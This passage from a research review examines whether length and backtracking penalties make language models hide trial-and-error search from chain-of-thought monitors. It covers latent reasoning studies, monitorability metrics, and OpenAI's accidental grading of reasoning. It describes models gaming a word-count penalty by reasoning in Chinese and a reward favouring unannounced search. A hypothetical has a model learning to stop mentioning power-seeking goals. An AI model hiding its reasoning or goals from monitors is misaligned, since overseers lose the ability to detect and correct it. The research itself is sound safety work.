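The bar for these figures is low, because a depth counts if the model does detectably better than guessing, even by a small margin, for at least one number of branches. But Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, so its limit after training may be higher than seven.

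Larger models improved much more in breadth than in depth. The small transformer failed with ten branches, while the fine-tuned language models handled ten easily. When the fine-tuned models failed on deeper puzzles, they had usually found the right branch but named a node partway along it, so they had run out of steps.

Models can also carry out a hidden procedure at depths where they fail to learn it directly. Models trained only on puzzles of depth six, seven or eight never did better than guessing, yet models trained at depth five could solve some puzzles at those depths. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small transformers trained on a mixture of shallow and deep puzzles reached near-perfect accuracy at 15 steps or more. The low ceiling therefore comes largely from all-or-nothing training at one depth. Developers normally train on problems that range from easy to hard, which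 is closer to the mixture, so a figure of five to eight steps may understate what a model could learn under a penalty.

A more basic reason for caution is that this puzzle doesn't require trial and error. Only one path leads from the target back to the source, so a model that starts at the target never has to choose. Attention patterns in the small transformer suggest that it worked backward in this way when there were three or more branches. With two branches the pattern was different, and the researchers suggest that the model may have followed one branch from the source and, if that branch didn't reach the target, picked the other by elimination. That would be a very small hidden search with one failed attempt, but the attention pattern is the only evidence for it.

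### Coconut and the claim of parallel search

Latent reasoning models get around the depth limit by feeding hidden states back into the network. Coconut, an influential early example introduced by Meta researchers in 2024, uses its last hidden state instead of a word as its next input. It does this several times in a row before returning to text.

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024, *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*) trained it by starting with ordinary written solutions and replacing one more written step with these hidden "continuous thoughts" at each stage, until no written steps were left. They tested the method on ProsQA, a set of puzzles with invented categories. The model has to work out which of two categories something belongs to by following links such as "every yumpus is a rempus".

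The small Coconut model got 97.0% right on ProsQA, compared with 77.5% for a model that wrote out its reasoning and 76.7% for one that answered directly. Hao and colleagues attributed the gain to breadth-first search, in which a model follows all the branches together, one level at a time. To examine the intermediate steps, they made the model switch back to text early. In one puzzle, after one continuous thought, it spread its probability over several next steps and gave the highest, 0.33, to "lempus". After two, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which lies on a different branch. A model that had followed only "lempus" could not have reached "rorpus" without going back.

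The paper's own comparisons raise doubts about this explanation. A model given the same staged training, but with identical pause tokens in place of the continuous thoughts, reached 96.6% accuracy. A model given the staged training with no thoughts at all reached 95.5%. Neither model could pass a hidden state from one step to the next, so most of the improvement must have come from the staged training.

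Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tested this by cutting the latent reasoning short and making the models answer. On ProsQA and a similar set of logic puzzles, Coconut and a related model, CODI, rarely needed any of their six latent steps to reach the answer they gave after full reasoning. Models that reasoned in text needed between 47% and 98% of their written steps. The researchers then trained models that could answer directly, after written reasoning, or after latent reasoning, so all three modes learned from the same data. On the logic puzzles, Coconut's latent mode did no better than its direct mode, and CODI's latent mode scored within 0.4 percentage points of its direct mode.

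Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that latent steps aren't necessary for good results on these puzzles. They acknowledge that the models might still search, either during the latent steps or while reading the question. Search while reading the question would happen in an ordinary forward pass. This is possible, since the puzzles need only three to six steps, but a model might also be using shortcuts in the way the puzzles were made.

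### Two cases of hidden search

Huginn, the latent reasoning model described earlier, has 3.5 billion parameters. Its developers trained it with varying numbers of passes, so its final layers can turn the hidden state after any pass into an answer. For *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye recorded 30 passes for each question, with the answer options in 25 different orders.

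The paper counts a reversal when the model prefers one answer for at least three passes in a row, later prefers another for at least three, and ends on that other answer. In 72% of reversals the model abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, in 22% the second closest, and in 6% the least close. These three wrong options account for all the reversals, so a third would be a better chance level than the paper's 25%, and 72% is well above both. The table shows no reversals away from a correct answer, which may mean that there were none or that they weren't counted.

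The model moved to the correct answer in 52% of the reversals and from one wrong answer to another in the rest. The paper also reports 34% higher accuracy when a reversal occurred than when none did, and describes backtracking as beneficial. This is only a correlation. The questions on which Huginn changed its preference may differ from the others in many ways, and nobody tested whether preventing a reversal made the answer worse. *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (2026) found that latent reasoning helps while it is still producing better candidates, but that later revisions add little lasting benefit and can undo earlier progress.

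Huginn explored for 54% more steps when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated, according to the body of *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*. According to the abstract, implausible options shorten exploration by 54%, but the figure in the body implies a reduction of about 35%.

*Not All Thinking Is Created Equal* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) provides stronger causal evidence, though from much smaller models. Cheng and Zhang extended the ProsQA puzzles. Each puzzle lists statements of the form "A is B", and the task is to find which of two candidates can be reached from a starting point. They trained five versions of the same four-layer network from scratch.

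| Model | What comes between question and answer |
|---|---|
| Direct | Nothing |
| Chain of thought | The shortest proof, in text |
| Pause token | Six identical filler tokens |
| Full latent | Six hidden states, each fed back in to produce the next |
| Bottleneck latent | The same, but the answer can draw only on these six states and not on the question |

All five models trained on the same 400,000 puzzles, which took three to six steps to solve, and most did well on new puzzles of this length. Cheng and Zhang then tested them on puzzles of seven to twelve steps. The two latent models were the most accurate, with the bottleneck version slightly ahead. The pause-token and direct models did clearly worse, and the chain-of-thought model did worst.

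To find out what the latent models were doing, the researchers made pairs of puzzles that differed only in two swapped links, which reversed the correct answer. They ran both puzzles, copied one hidden state from the second run into the first, recomputed everything after it, and checked whether the answer flipped. If the model explores outward from the starting point, a swap near the start should matter in early states and a swap farther away only in later ones. The bottleneck model showed this pattern clearly, the full latent model less clearly, and the pause-token model not at all.

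They then removed parts of the bottleneck model's recurrent computation one by one and found that 8 of its 20 components were enough to reproduce most of its choices. On the longer puzzles, the reduced network made the same choice as the full one 91% of the time, compared with 53% when they removed those eight instead. The hidden state represents the nodes found to be reachable so far. One attention head finds the statements that begin with those nodes and retrieves the nodes they lead to. Another component adds the new nodes to the state, and several heads compare the state with the two candidates. One latent step can cover more than one link, so six states can handle twelve links.

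This is a search, and the transplants show that the model's answer depends on it. But the model follows all the branches at the same time, so it doesn't try one branch and then give it up when it fails.

### A model that may never have learned to search

The chain-of-thought model, which did poorly, was trained in a way that resembled fine-tuning on cleaned solutions. It learned from shortest proofs, which contain only the links that lead to the answer and no dead ends. Such a proof gives the correct first link immediately, with no text showing how to find it.

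The chain-of-thought model learned to guess the correct first node from its links. In the training puzzles, that node tended to have fewer incoming and more outgoing links than the alternatives, and the model tended to choose nodes that fit this pattern. When Cheng and Zhang rearranged links so that the pattern favored a wrong node, the model's first steps and final answers both got worse, while the other models' performance hardly changed. The direct and pause-token models relied on a different clue, the number of links leading to each candidate.

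So trial and error may never have developed in this model, which would leave none to remove or hide. It had no examples of search in its text, and a shortcut was good enough on the training puzzles. Its first guesses would look excellent until the puzzles got longer.

The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, though. No model was trained on proofs with dead ends left in, so we can't tell whether leaving them out mattered. The longer puzzles also required longer proofs than the model had ever written, and models can fail at that for reasons unrelated to search. These were also tiny networks with no other training. By contrast, a large reasoning model that already backtracks before a developer starts cleaning up its traces has a search procedure to lose or hide.

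### Can anyone read the hidden search?

Hidden reasoning can sometimes be read. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also studied grade-school math problems, where the latent steps do matter. They translated each latent state into the ten words or numbers it most resembled, then checked whether these included the steps of a known correct solution in a possible order. In one problem, the model must find the total time someone spent on three crosswords of 10 minutes each and eight sudokus of 5 minutes each. A Coconut model's latent states contained 30, then 40, then 70, which are the two intermediate results and the answer.

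They found a complete solution this way for 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems, depending on the model. An earlier workshop version by Dilgren and Wiegreffe reports 71% to 93% for correct answers and only 24% to 36% for incorrect ones. The researchers also developed a method that can be used without knowing the solution in advance. It generates a hypothesis about what a latent state might represent, then tests whether the state changes as expected when the question changes. It also worked for most correct answers but only a minority of incorrect ones.

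These methods were designed to find the steps that lead to an answer, not candidates that the model considered and dropped. They work worst when the model gets the answer wrong, which is when a reader would most like to know what it tried.

Longer computations can also be harder to read from a model's latent states. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained small CODI models to update a number repeatedly. Each update multiplied the number by the next input, added 1 and kept the remainder after division by 50. With two or three updates, Liang and Pan could read the intermediate results from the latent states. With four or more, they could reliably read only the last one or two.

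The model may not have needed the earlier results. Multiplying by 10, for example, leaves only five possible remainders after division by 50, so most of the earlier information no longer matters. When the researchers divided by a prime number instead, the updates stopped discarding information this way. Accuracy fell, and the readable intermediate results weakened or disappeared. The model had apparently relied on skipping steps.

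### Would a penalty create such a search in an ordinary model?

The latent models have a different architecture from ordinary ones, but a penalty changes only a model's weights, so it can't lift an ordinary model's depth limit. Redwood Research designed its measure so that a model's depth stays the same under reinforcement learning, even with harsh length penalties or supervision of the chain of thought.

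Latent models also learn under easier conditions than models trained by reinforcement learning on text. Training can adjust a latent model's hidden states directly, by calculating how a small change in each one would affect the answer, while reinforcement learning on text can only make some of the model's existing outputs more or less likely. Coconut still needed written solutions to guide its training. Without the staged training that used them, it scored 76.1% on ProsQA and 14.4% on grade-school math, no better than a model that answered directly. Cheng and Zhang succeeded without staged training, but only on one narrow kind of puzzle.

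A method by Deng and colleagues, which Hao and colleagues use for comparison, is a closer parallel to a penalty. It gradually removes the written steps from an ordinary transformer's training examples until only the answer is left. On grade-school math, the small model got 30.0% right this way, compared with 16.5% when trained without written steps and 42.9% when it wrote them out. So an ordinary model can move part of its written reasoning into its activations when the text is removed gradually, but it loses the rest. A penalty that a developer slowly increases might work similarly. But the removed steps were correct, and the training always showed the model the right answer instead of making it find one.

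The depth limit also applies only to the computation between one written token and the next. A model that writes a clean thirty-step solution gets a new pass at every token, so it could look a few steps ahead each time before committing to a step. It could then avoid any dead end that appears within a few steps, as in Qin and colleagues' Countdown experiment, where leaving out the last step of each line of search did no harm. But the model can't detect in one pass that a branch will fail if the failure comes only after thirty dependent steps.

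There is little sign that models look far ahead by default. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tried to predict a model's upcoming tokens from its hidden states. For the next two tokens, the top five guesses included the right one more than half the time, but predictions further ahead worked only on tasks with a very regular structure. These models could write their steps down, though, so they had no need to look further.

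## What do penalties on length and on backtracking do?

A length penalty is the most common penalty that affects failed branches, so most of the evidence about penalizing these branches comes from experiments on length. A few researchers have also penalized the words that signal backtracking.

### Three ways to reward shorter reasoning

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared three widely used methods on three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In the formulas, *y* is a response, |*y*| is its length in tokens, and the bracketed term is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

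ThinkPrune sets a hard budget. It cuts every response off after *L* tokens and scores what is left:

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}(\text{clip}(y, L))]$$

L1 puts a target length *b* in the prompt, which varies from example to example, and subtracts reward for missing the target in either direction:

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}(y)] - \alpha\,\big|\,b - |y|\,\big|$$

The group length penalty compares each response with the others that the model wrote for the same problem. If the shortest has $n_{\min}$ tokens and the longest $n_{\max}$, response *i* gets a length score of

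$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{|y_i| - n_{\min}}{n_{\max} - n_{\min}}$$

A correct response receives a reward of 1 + *βλ*, where *β* sets the strength of the penalty. A wrong response gains no reward for being short but still loses reward for being long.

Suppose a model solves an easy problem three times, in 200, 300 and 400 tokens.

| Length of correct response | ThinkPrune, budget 4,000 | L1, target 1,000 | Group length penalty |
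|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 1 | 1 − 800*α* | 1 + 0.5*β* |
| 300 tokens | 1 | 1 − 700*α* | 1 |
| 400 tokens | 1 | 1 − 600*α* | 1 − 0.5*β* |

Only the group length penalty pushes these short responses to become even shorter. It would give the same three rewards to responses of 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, so the pressure doesn't weaken as the model improves. ThinkPrune rewards all three equally, and L1 gives the longest the highest reward.

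Under ThinkPrune, a failed branch doesn't affect the reward unless it pushes the answer past the token limit, in which case the model loses the whole reward. That mostly happens on hard problems, where the model is most likely to need its failed branches. The group length penalty instead reduces the reward slightly for a failed branch on every problem, including those where the branch was a waste of tokens.

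### What the model cuts first

Length penalties seem to remove waste at first and useful reasoning later. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) tracked the correlation between response length and correctness while training a model with a length penalty. Early in training the correlation was negative, so the penalty favored responses that were more likely to be correct. As training went on, the correlation moved toward zero. A stronger penalty shortened responses faster, but training accuracy also fell faster.

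A length penalty quickly lowers a model's accuracy when its solutions contain little waste. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a test on Llama-3.2-1B, whose solutions to grade-school math problems averaged only 78.4 tokens before this training. The reward was 1 for a correct answer minus 0.005 per token. After 50 training steps, the average length had dropped to 29.4 tokens and accuracy from 53.9% to 35.6%.

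If we apply the reward formula to these test results, the average reward rises from 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 to 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209. Using 49 fewer tokens raised the reward by 0.245, while getting fewer answers right lowered it by 0.183. This is the outcome in which the model stops doing the work, and the size of the penalty explains it.

Larger reasoning models have much more reasoning to cut. The table shows accuracy and average reasoning length on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 math problems, for the models that Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained.

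| Model | Original | ThinkPrune | Group length penalty | L1, target 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 92%, 4,406 tokens | 91%, 1,781 | 91%, 855 | 68%, 347 |
| Qwen3-4B | 89%, 5,497 tokens | 93%, 1,061 | 90%, 893 | 69%, 436 |
| Olmo3-7B | 92%, 5,050 tokens | 93%, 3,410 | 90%, 1,467 | 68%, 1,231 |

(The L1 figure for Qwen3-8B comes from 100 of the 500 problems.)

Under the group length penalty, Qwen3-8B wrote about a fifth as much and lost one percentage point of accuracy. Either most of its original text on these problems was redundant, or the model learned to solve them without it. Length alone doesn't explain the accuracy lost under L1, though. With an L1 target of 3,000 tokens, Olmo3-7B wrote 1,422 tokens on average and got 67% right, but under the group length penalty it wrote about as much and got 90% right.

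These problems are fairly easy for the models, so they are a poor test of whether a penalty removes search that a model needs. Averaging over several benchmarks can also hide a loss on the harder ones. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for TLMRE, an earlier method for shortening reasoning, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Responses became 58% shorter and average accuracy over five benchmarks rose by 1.4 points, but the gain came from the easier sets. Accuracy on grade-school math rose from 78.5% to 84.3%, while accuracy fell from 30.0% to 25.8% on the 2024 AIME and from 21.4% to 19.6% on the 2025 AIME. The AIME drops are uncertain, but we would expect this pattern if the penalty cut some needed search along with the waste.

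### Does the shorter text still predict the model's answers?

Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained their models on about 2,200 competition math problems, then examined their reasoning on quite different tasks. They measured faithfulness by how much the chain of thought helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case.

In one task, for example, the model reads a description of a patient and decides whether she has diabetes. Three other language models then see that description and the answer, and predict what the first model will say about a similar patient. They do this once without the chain of thought and once with it. If they are right in a share $a_{\text{no}}$ of cases without it and $a_{\text{cot}}$ with it, the normalized gain is

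$$\text{NSG} = \frac{a_{\text{cot}} - a_{\text{no}}}{1 - a_{\text{no}}}$$

For the original Olmo3-7B, predictions were right 64.2% of the time without the chain of thought and 77.9% with it. The chain of thought therefore raised accuracy by 13.7 points, or 38.4% of the 35.8 points needed to reach 100%.

Each of the three models was trained in five settings: L1 with three target lengths, ThinkPrune, and the group length penalty. The gain was significantly lower than the original model's in 11 of the 15 settings. On Olmo3-7B, L1 cut the text by about 70% and the gain fell from 38.4% to around 21%. The exceptions include some large cuts in length. ThinkPrune shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 42% with no significant loss of gain, and the group length penalty shortened it by 65% while the gain rose from 29.8% to 33.1%.

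Most of the decline came from models answering less consistently, not from missing text. If a model gives different answers to the same question on different runs, nobody can predict them reliably, however good its explanation is. Lewis-Lim and colleagues had each model answer every question ten times and calculated how well a perfect predictor could do. This ceiling fell in most settings, and the drop accounted for more than half of the loss in 8 of the 11 settings where the loss was significant. Across all 15 settings, the change in the gain correlated more strongly with the change in consistency (0.87) than with the change in length (0.46).

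The gain fell most on the diabetes task, from 76.7% to 11.8%. The original Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and no for 99% of the others, and its reasoning described glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it answered yes in 91% of samples for diabetic levels, about half for prediabetic levels and a quarter for normal levels. Its reasoning still described glucose as the main risk factor.

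This suggests that the model more likely dropped its checks than moved them into its activations. If it had moved them intact, its answers should be as consistent as before. Without them, it would be more likely to settle on the first answer it generated, which can differ from run to run. Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it can't fully account for the results because consistency rose on some tasks.

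In some cases the text itself became less informative. When a small change in the input changed the model's answer, reading the original models' reasoning made predictions 2 to 3 points worse. After training, predictions lost another 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings. In an example from before the training, Olmo3-7B considered a patient's low genetic risk, set it aside and settled on glucose. All three predictors concluded that genetic risk didn't matter, but the model changed its answer when that risk went from low to medium. A model's record of what it ruled out can therefore mislead readers even when no penalty has been applied.

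### Does it still reveal what influenced the answer?

The second test measures monitorability. The researchers add a cue that pushes the model toward a particular answer. A monitor then reads only the chain of thought and judges whether the cue influenced the model. In one set of questions, the cue is the user's opinion, either stated outright or implied by sources such as emails and browsing history. In the other, the cue is a sentence in a medical exam question that falsely suggests most doctors or colleagues favor a wrong answer.

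The score, called g-mean², comes from OpenAI researchers. It has to deal with the fact that a model might have given the cued answer anyway. Suppose it gives that answer 20% of the time without the cue and 50% of the time with it. Then the cue caused at least 30 of every 50 cued answers, or 60%, and a useful monitor should flag at least that share. If it flags only 45%, its adjusted detection rate is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. The score multiplies this by the monitor's accuracy on cases it should not flag, averaged (as a geometric mean) over questions with and without the cue. If those accuracies are 0.90 and 0.95, the score is

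$$0.75 \times \sqrt{0.90 \times 0.95} \approx 0.69$$

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, as does one that flags nothing.

Monitorability fell much less than faithfulness. When the cue was the user's opinion, no model's score dropped by more than 0.08 after training, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. With the medical cues, most losses were 0.1 or less. The exception was L1 with the shortest target, which lowered the score by more than 0.2 on all three models, including from 0.87 to 0.62 on Qwen3-4B.

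Scores depended on how much training had shortened the reasoning relative to the original model. Olmo3-7B under the shortest L1 target produced more text than Qwen3-8B under ThinkPrune but scored lower, at 0.49 against 0.83.

The cue's influence disappeared from the text in two ways. Under the shortest target, Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the cue, and the monitor judged that it had ignored the cue in 40% of responses that gave the cued answer, up from 6%. Qwen3-4B kept mentioning the cue but more often treated it as confirming a conclusion it had reached on medical grounds (37% of such responses, up from 11%).

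Some models also became easier to mislead. When Olmo3-7B read that doctors most often make a certain diagnosis, which was in fact wrong, its probability of giving that diagnosis rose by 25 percentage points before training and by 39 after training with the group length penalty. This would also be consistent with less checking. But models did not become more likely to agree with the user's opinion, and Qwen3-8B's response to the medical cues changed little.

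### Why this says little about hidden search

A model needs only one sentence to admit that colleagues favor answer A, and that fits within almost any length limit. Only a severe length penalty conflicts with writing that sentence, so by the reasoning of Kaufmann et al., we would expect monitorability to survive milder penalties. A record of failed attempts can take up most of a trace, so a much milder penalty may be enough to remove it.

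The tests also don't measure whether a model rejected other candidates. Suppose a model considers four diagnoses in its activations, rejects three and then writes that it will go with its colleagues' choice. A monitor would correctly report that the cue influenced the model, and the model would get full marks. The hidden search would affect neither score unless it made the model's answers harder to predict.

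Lewis-Lim and colleagues could not test long agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps with tools, because even models with 32 billion parameters could not reliably complete the available tests. Those tasks often require trial and error that a model can't do internally.

### Conflicting results on length

An earlier paper, *Reasoning Under Pressure* by MacDermott and colleagues (2025), penalized the number of words. It found no consistent effect on monitorability, according to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, but its models learned to exploit the reward by reasoning in Chinese. This probably worked because Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a program that counts words by looking for spaces would find very few. The reasoning escaped the penalty, but anyone who reads Chinese could still follow it. A penalty on tokens would close this loophole, because a tokenizer divides up Chinese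 text too.

In the same study, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) also rewarded models directly when a monitor judged them correctly. They report limited and inconsistent gains, perhaps because a yes-or-no signal gives the model little information about how its reasoning should change.

Anwar and colleagues found a clearer downside to shortening the reasoning. They trained GPT-OSS 120B with a length penalty, had another model rate its reasoning from 0 to 4 for coverage and for legibility, and combined the two ratings into one score.

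| Questions | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| AIME (competition math) | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

The decline was smallest on the general-knowledge questions. Lower coverage suggests that the model either took some steps without writing them down or answered without taking them, but the rating can't distinguish between the two. It also wouldn't detect the removal of failed branches, as with the cleaned 24 trace.

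The shorter reasoning caused only part of the decline. Anwar and colleagues trained the 200-step model further with a reward for reasoning that carries information about the output. The model regained 56% of the score it had lost on the science questions and kept 80% of the token savings.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which also looks at length, presents 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some add a cue, as Lewis-Lim and colleagues did. Others check whether a monitor can predict a property of the output, such as cheating. In a third kind, experts list the few possible ways to solve a problem, such as the theorems that would work, and the monitor has to identify which one the model used. This kind comes closest to detecting search, but it tests only for the successful route, not the ones the model gave up.

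Across these tests, models that thought for longer were easier to monitor. OpenAI trained a family of models that varied a hundredfold in pretraining compute, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A small model that reasons a lot can match the capability of a large model that reasons little, and it was easier to monitor. This fits the idea that a larger model can do more in its activations for each token it writes. Switching to the small model makes monitoring easier but uses more compute or gives up a little capability, which is another form of the monitorability tax. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend well.

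OpenAI also tracked monitorability through two of its large reinforcement learning runs, where it rose in the early steps and then changed little. OpenAI treats this as two data points and doesn't rule out a decline at larger scales. Its tests of its latest model, mentioned earlier, have since shown a substantial decrease in monitorability. The two runs don't isolate the effect of a length penalty, but OpenAI lists limits on reasoning length among the ways training could reduce monitorability, because they encourage a model to reason less.

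A smaller experiment suggests the opposite. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math problems with three caps on response length. Average monitorability was 0.36 with a cap of 4,096 tokens, 0.34 with 6,144 and 0.29 with 8,192. The difference was largest on coding questions (0.47 with the tightest cap, 0.30 with the loosest) and barely visible on general questions. The model with the loosest cap solved slightly more problems. Xiong and colleagues suggest that allowing long responses encourages diffuse, repetitive reasoning that is harder to monitor.

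These results conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's finding is about how long a finished model thinks, while Xiong and colleagues changed the constraints on a model during training. A cap could make the text clearer if it mainly removes rambling, or less informative if it removes needed steps. The three methods of Lewis-Lim and colleagues cover both cases.

Xiong and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with all scores based on cues. As monitorability rose in training, the model's answers put more attention (the weight a network gives to earlier text) on the prompt, but not on the reasoning. Since the cue is in the prompt, a model could score well by mentioning it even if its answer depends little on its written reasoning. They warn that this could create a false sense of monitorability. They also found lower scores on harder problems, where failed branches matter most.

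### Penalizing the words that announce backtracking

Some direct evidence suggests that length penalties discourage backtracking. *REA-RL* (2025) added a reward for words such as "wait", "alternatively" and "check" to keep its length reward from favoring short responses with no reflection. A response lost reward only if its density of these words was in the lowest fifth of densities in the training data. This encourages the model to keep using the words, but it could do so by writing "wait" without reconsidering anything.

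Yu and colleagues did the opposite and penalized such words. They had noticed that two small reasoning models wrote more of them on harder problems, and that wrong answers to AIME problems contained more of them than right ones. *Don't Overthink it* (2025) reports a similar pattern, with fewer backtracks in correct traces than in incorrect ones for every model and benchmark it tested. Hard problems may cause both the backtracking and the errors, as may also be true of the late backtracks in *The Shape of Overthinking*.

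Their method, ARLCP, counts reflection words by matching keywords. Call this count *R*, the length of the response *N*, and let *C* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward is

$$r = C\,\big(1 - \alpha_1 f(R) - \alpha_2 f(N)\big)$$

where *f* compares the response with the model's other correct responses to the same problem:

$$f(R) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{R - \text{mean}(R_{\text{correct}})}{\text{std}(R_{\text{correct}})}\right)$$

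The function *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A response with an average number of reflection words gets 0.5, one a standard deviation above average gets 0.73, and one a standard deviation below gets 0.27.

The weight α₁ depends on the problem's estimated difficulty, and α₂ is the rest of a fixed total. The method estimates difficulty from the same word count, so a response that avoids the counted words also makes the problem look easier.

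On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, ARLCP cut average response length by 53.1% and raised accuracy by 5.8 points. On a 7-billion-parameter model, it cut length by 35.0% and raised accuracy by 2.7 points. These figures compare the trained models with the originals, which did not have this training on math problems, so some of the improvement may come from the training rather than the penalty.

If the gains are real, the models kept whatever search they needed on most of these problems. They may have dropped useless reflection or learned to guess better. Renaming backtracks alone can't explain the result, because the text also became much shorter. But accuracy and length don't show whether the models still tried several candidates in the remaining text.

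An example with invented numbers shows what the reward favors, with α₁ = 0.2 and no length term. The model in this example solves 90% of a set of problems if it backtracks openly, which puts *R* one standard deviation above average, and 50% if it doesn't backtrack. It could also backtrack just as well without the listed words, for instance by starting a new line with the next candidate.

| Strategy | Accuracy | *f*(*R*) | Average reward |
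|---|---|---|---|
| Backtrack with "wait" | 90% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Don't backtrack | 50% | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Backtrack without the listed words | 90% | 0.27 | 0.85 |

A wrong answer earns nothing, so the model has little reason to give up a search that works. This makes the penalty much gentler than the one in the coin-flip experiments of Skaf and colleagues, where guessing could earn more than open reasoning. But the model's best strategy is to keep searching without announcing failed attempts. It doesn't need coded language to do this, and it already does so at times, as the Countdown models of Gandhi and colleagues did without any penalty. The length penalty would then favor shorter notes on each candidate.

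Other methods remove the words without penalizing them. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes training with a length penalty in which the researchers also block "wait" whenever the model gives it a probability below 0.3. The model then learns from responses without the second thoughts that a low-probability "wait" would have started. The researchers would have preferred to block the word only in correct responses, but they can't know in advance which responses will be correct.

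Two other methods act only after training, while the model generates text. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!* (2025) suppresses reflection words, while *Fewer Tokens, Smaller Cache* (2026) makes them less likely by an amount that depends on how good the last step was. Neither changes the model's weights, so it can't learn to hide its search. It can still use a different phrase, or switch to another candidate without saying so, if it already tends to do that.

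### The experiment nobody seems to have done

No published study appears to have penalized backtracking or failed branches during training and then checked the model's activations for the search missing from its text. The studies of length penalties examine the written reasoning, and Yu and colleagues report accuracy and length. The studies that found search in hidden states used models built or trained to reason there, not models under a penalty.

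Researchers could combine existing methods to test whether such a penalty removes trial and error or hides it. They could take problems that a model can't solve without backtracking, such as hard Sudoku, and penalize the model for every candidate it abandons, whatever words it uses. If it still solved the problems, they could search its activations for candidates it didn't write down and swap those activations between runs, as Cheng and Zhang did.

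## What is known about models trained by the large developers?

Companies that sell access to their models publish little about how they reward reasoning. But in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that they had accidentally let graders read the chain of thought while training recent models. Neither company intended to penalize failed attempts, but a grader that reads the reasoning can lower the score for anything in it, including those attempts.

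### OpenAI's accidental grading

OpenAI uses language models as graders during reinforcement learning, and their scores count toward the reward. The company built a system that detects whether graders receive the chain of thought, then used it to scan past training runs. It found that graders had received the chain of thought during part of the training of some recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader that received it scored 1.5% of the attempts.

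OpenAI investigated whether accidentally grading the chain of thought during RL had made the models harder to monitor. It shared a draft of its findings with outside researchers, who responded in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI compared graders that could see the chain of thought with graders that couldn't. They disagreed about as often as two graders that couldn't see it but had slightly different prompts. OpenAI's monitorability score also stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

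Finally, OpenAI ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on the chain of thought. All but one applied that pressure to more samples than the accidental grading had in any released model, and the properties OpenAI tracked did not change substantially. One of these properties was how confident the reasoning sounded. That result is the most relevant to failed attempts, because a grader that rewards confident reasoning would presumably give a lower score to reasoning that includes "wait, that's wrong". OpenAI concluded that the accidental grading was unlikely to have had substantial effects.

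### What a small effect could hide

Redwood Research mostly agrees. The tests rule out that seeing the reasoning had a huge, easily measured effect on the graders, which was plausible beforehand. Redwood considers this moderately strong evidence that the training did not harm monitorability, and estimates that it removes 80% of the extra concern about deploying the models.

These tests could still miss small effects. If two graders with slightly different prompts disagree on 3% of attempts, for example, the comparison can't rule out that seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the scores. In a large enough training run, the model could learn something from even such rare changes.

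The review gives a hypothetical example. Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected attempts, the model mentions in its chain of thought that it wants power, and the grader lowers the score in those cases only. The model learns not to mention this goal, and nothing else about its reasoning changes, so the monitorability score stays the same. The share of all attempts in which the grader penalizes the model is

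$$1.5\% \times 0.1\% = 0.000015$$

or 1.5 in 100,000. The review prints 1.5 in 10,000, which would be right if the model mentioned the goal in 1% of the affected attempts.

The corrected figure makes the example ten times weaker, but it may still describe a lot of training. Redwood Research guesses that the whole run might have used ten trillion tokens. If so, the penalized attempts would contain about 150 million tokens, or 1.5 billion if the rate of mentions were 1%. The review argues that even a tiny fraction of such a run could exceed the training in almost all published research on how quickly monitorability breaks down. OpenAI knows the real scale but treats it as commercially sensitive.

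OpenAI's added experiments partly answer this concern, since they had more affected samples than the accident. But a model may learn to stop mentioning a rare goal much faster or slower than it learns to sound confident. OpenAI staff told the reviewers that they considered the hypothetical unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood Research estimates a chance of about 3% that the training suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or similarly concerning content. Even then, it expects that the chain of thought would usually still reveal an attempt to do damage, so the main loss would be evidence about the model's goals.

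### Failed branches are common

A grader that penalized failed branches would find them in many of the attempts it scored, compared with one in a thousand in the hypothetical about power-seeking. The pressure against failed branches could therefore be hundreds of times greater.

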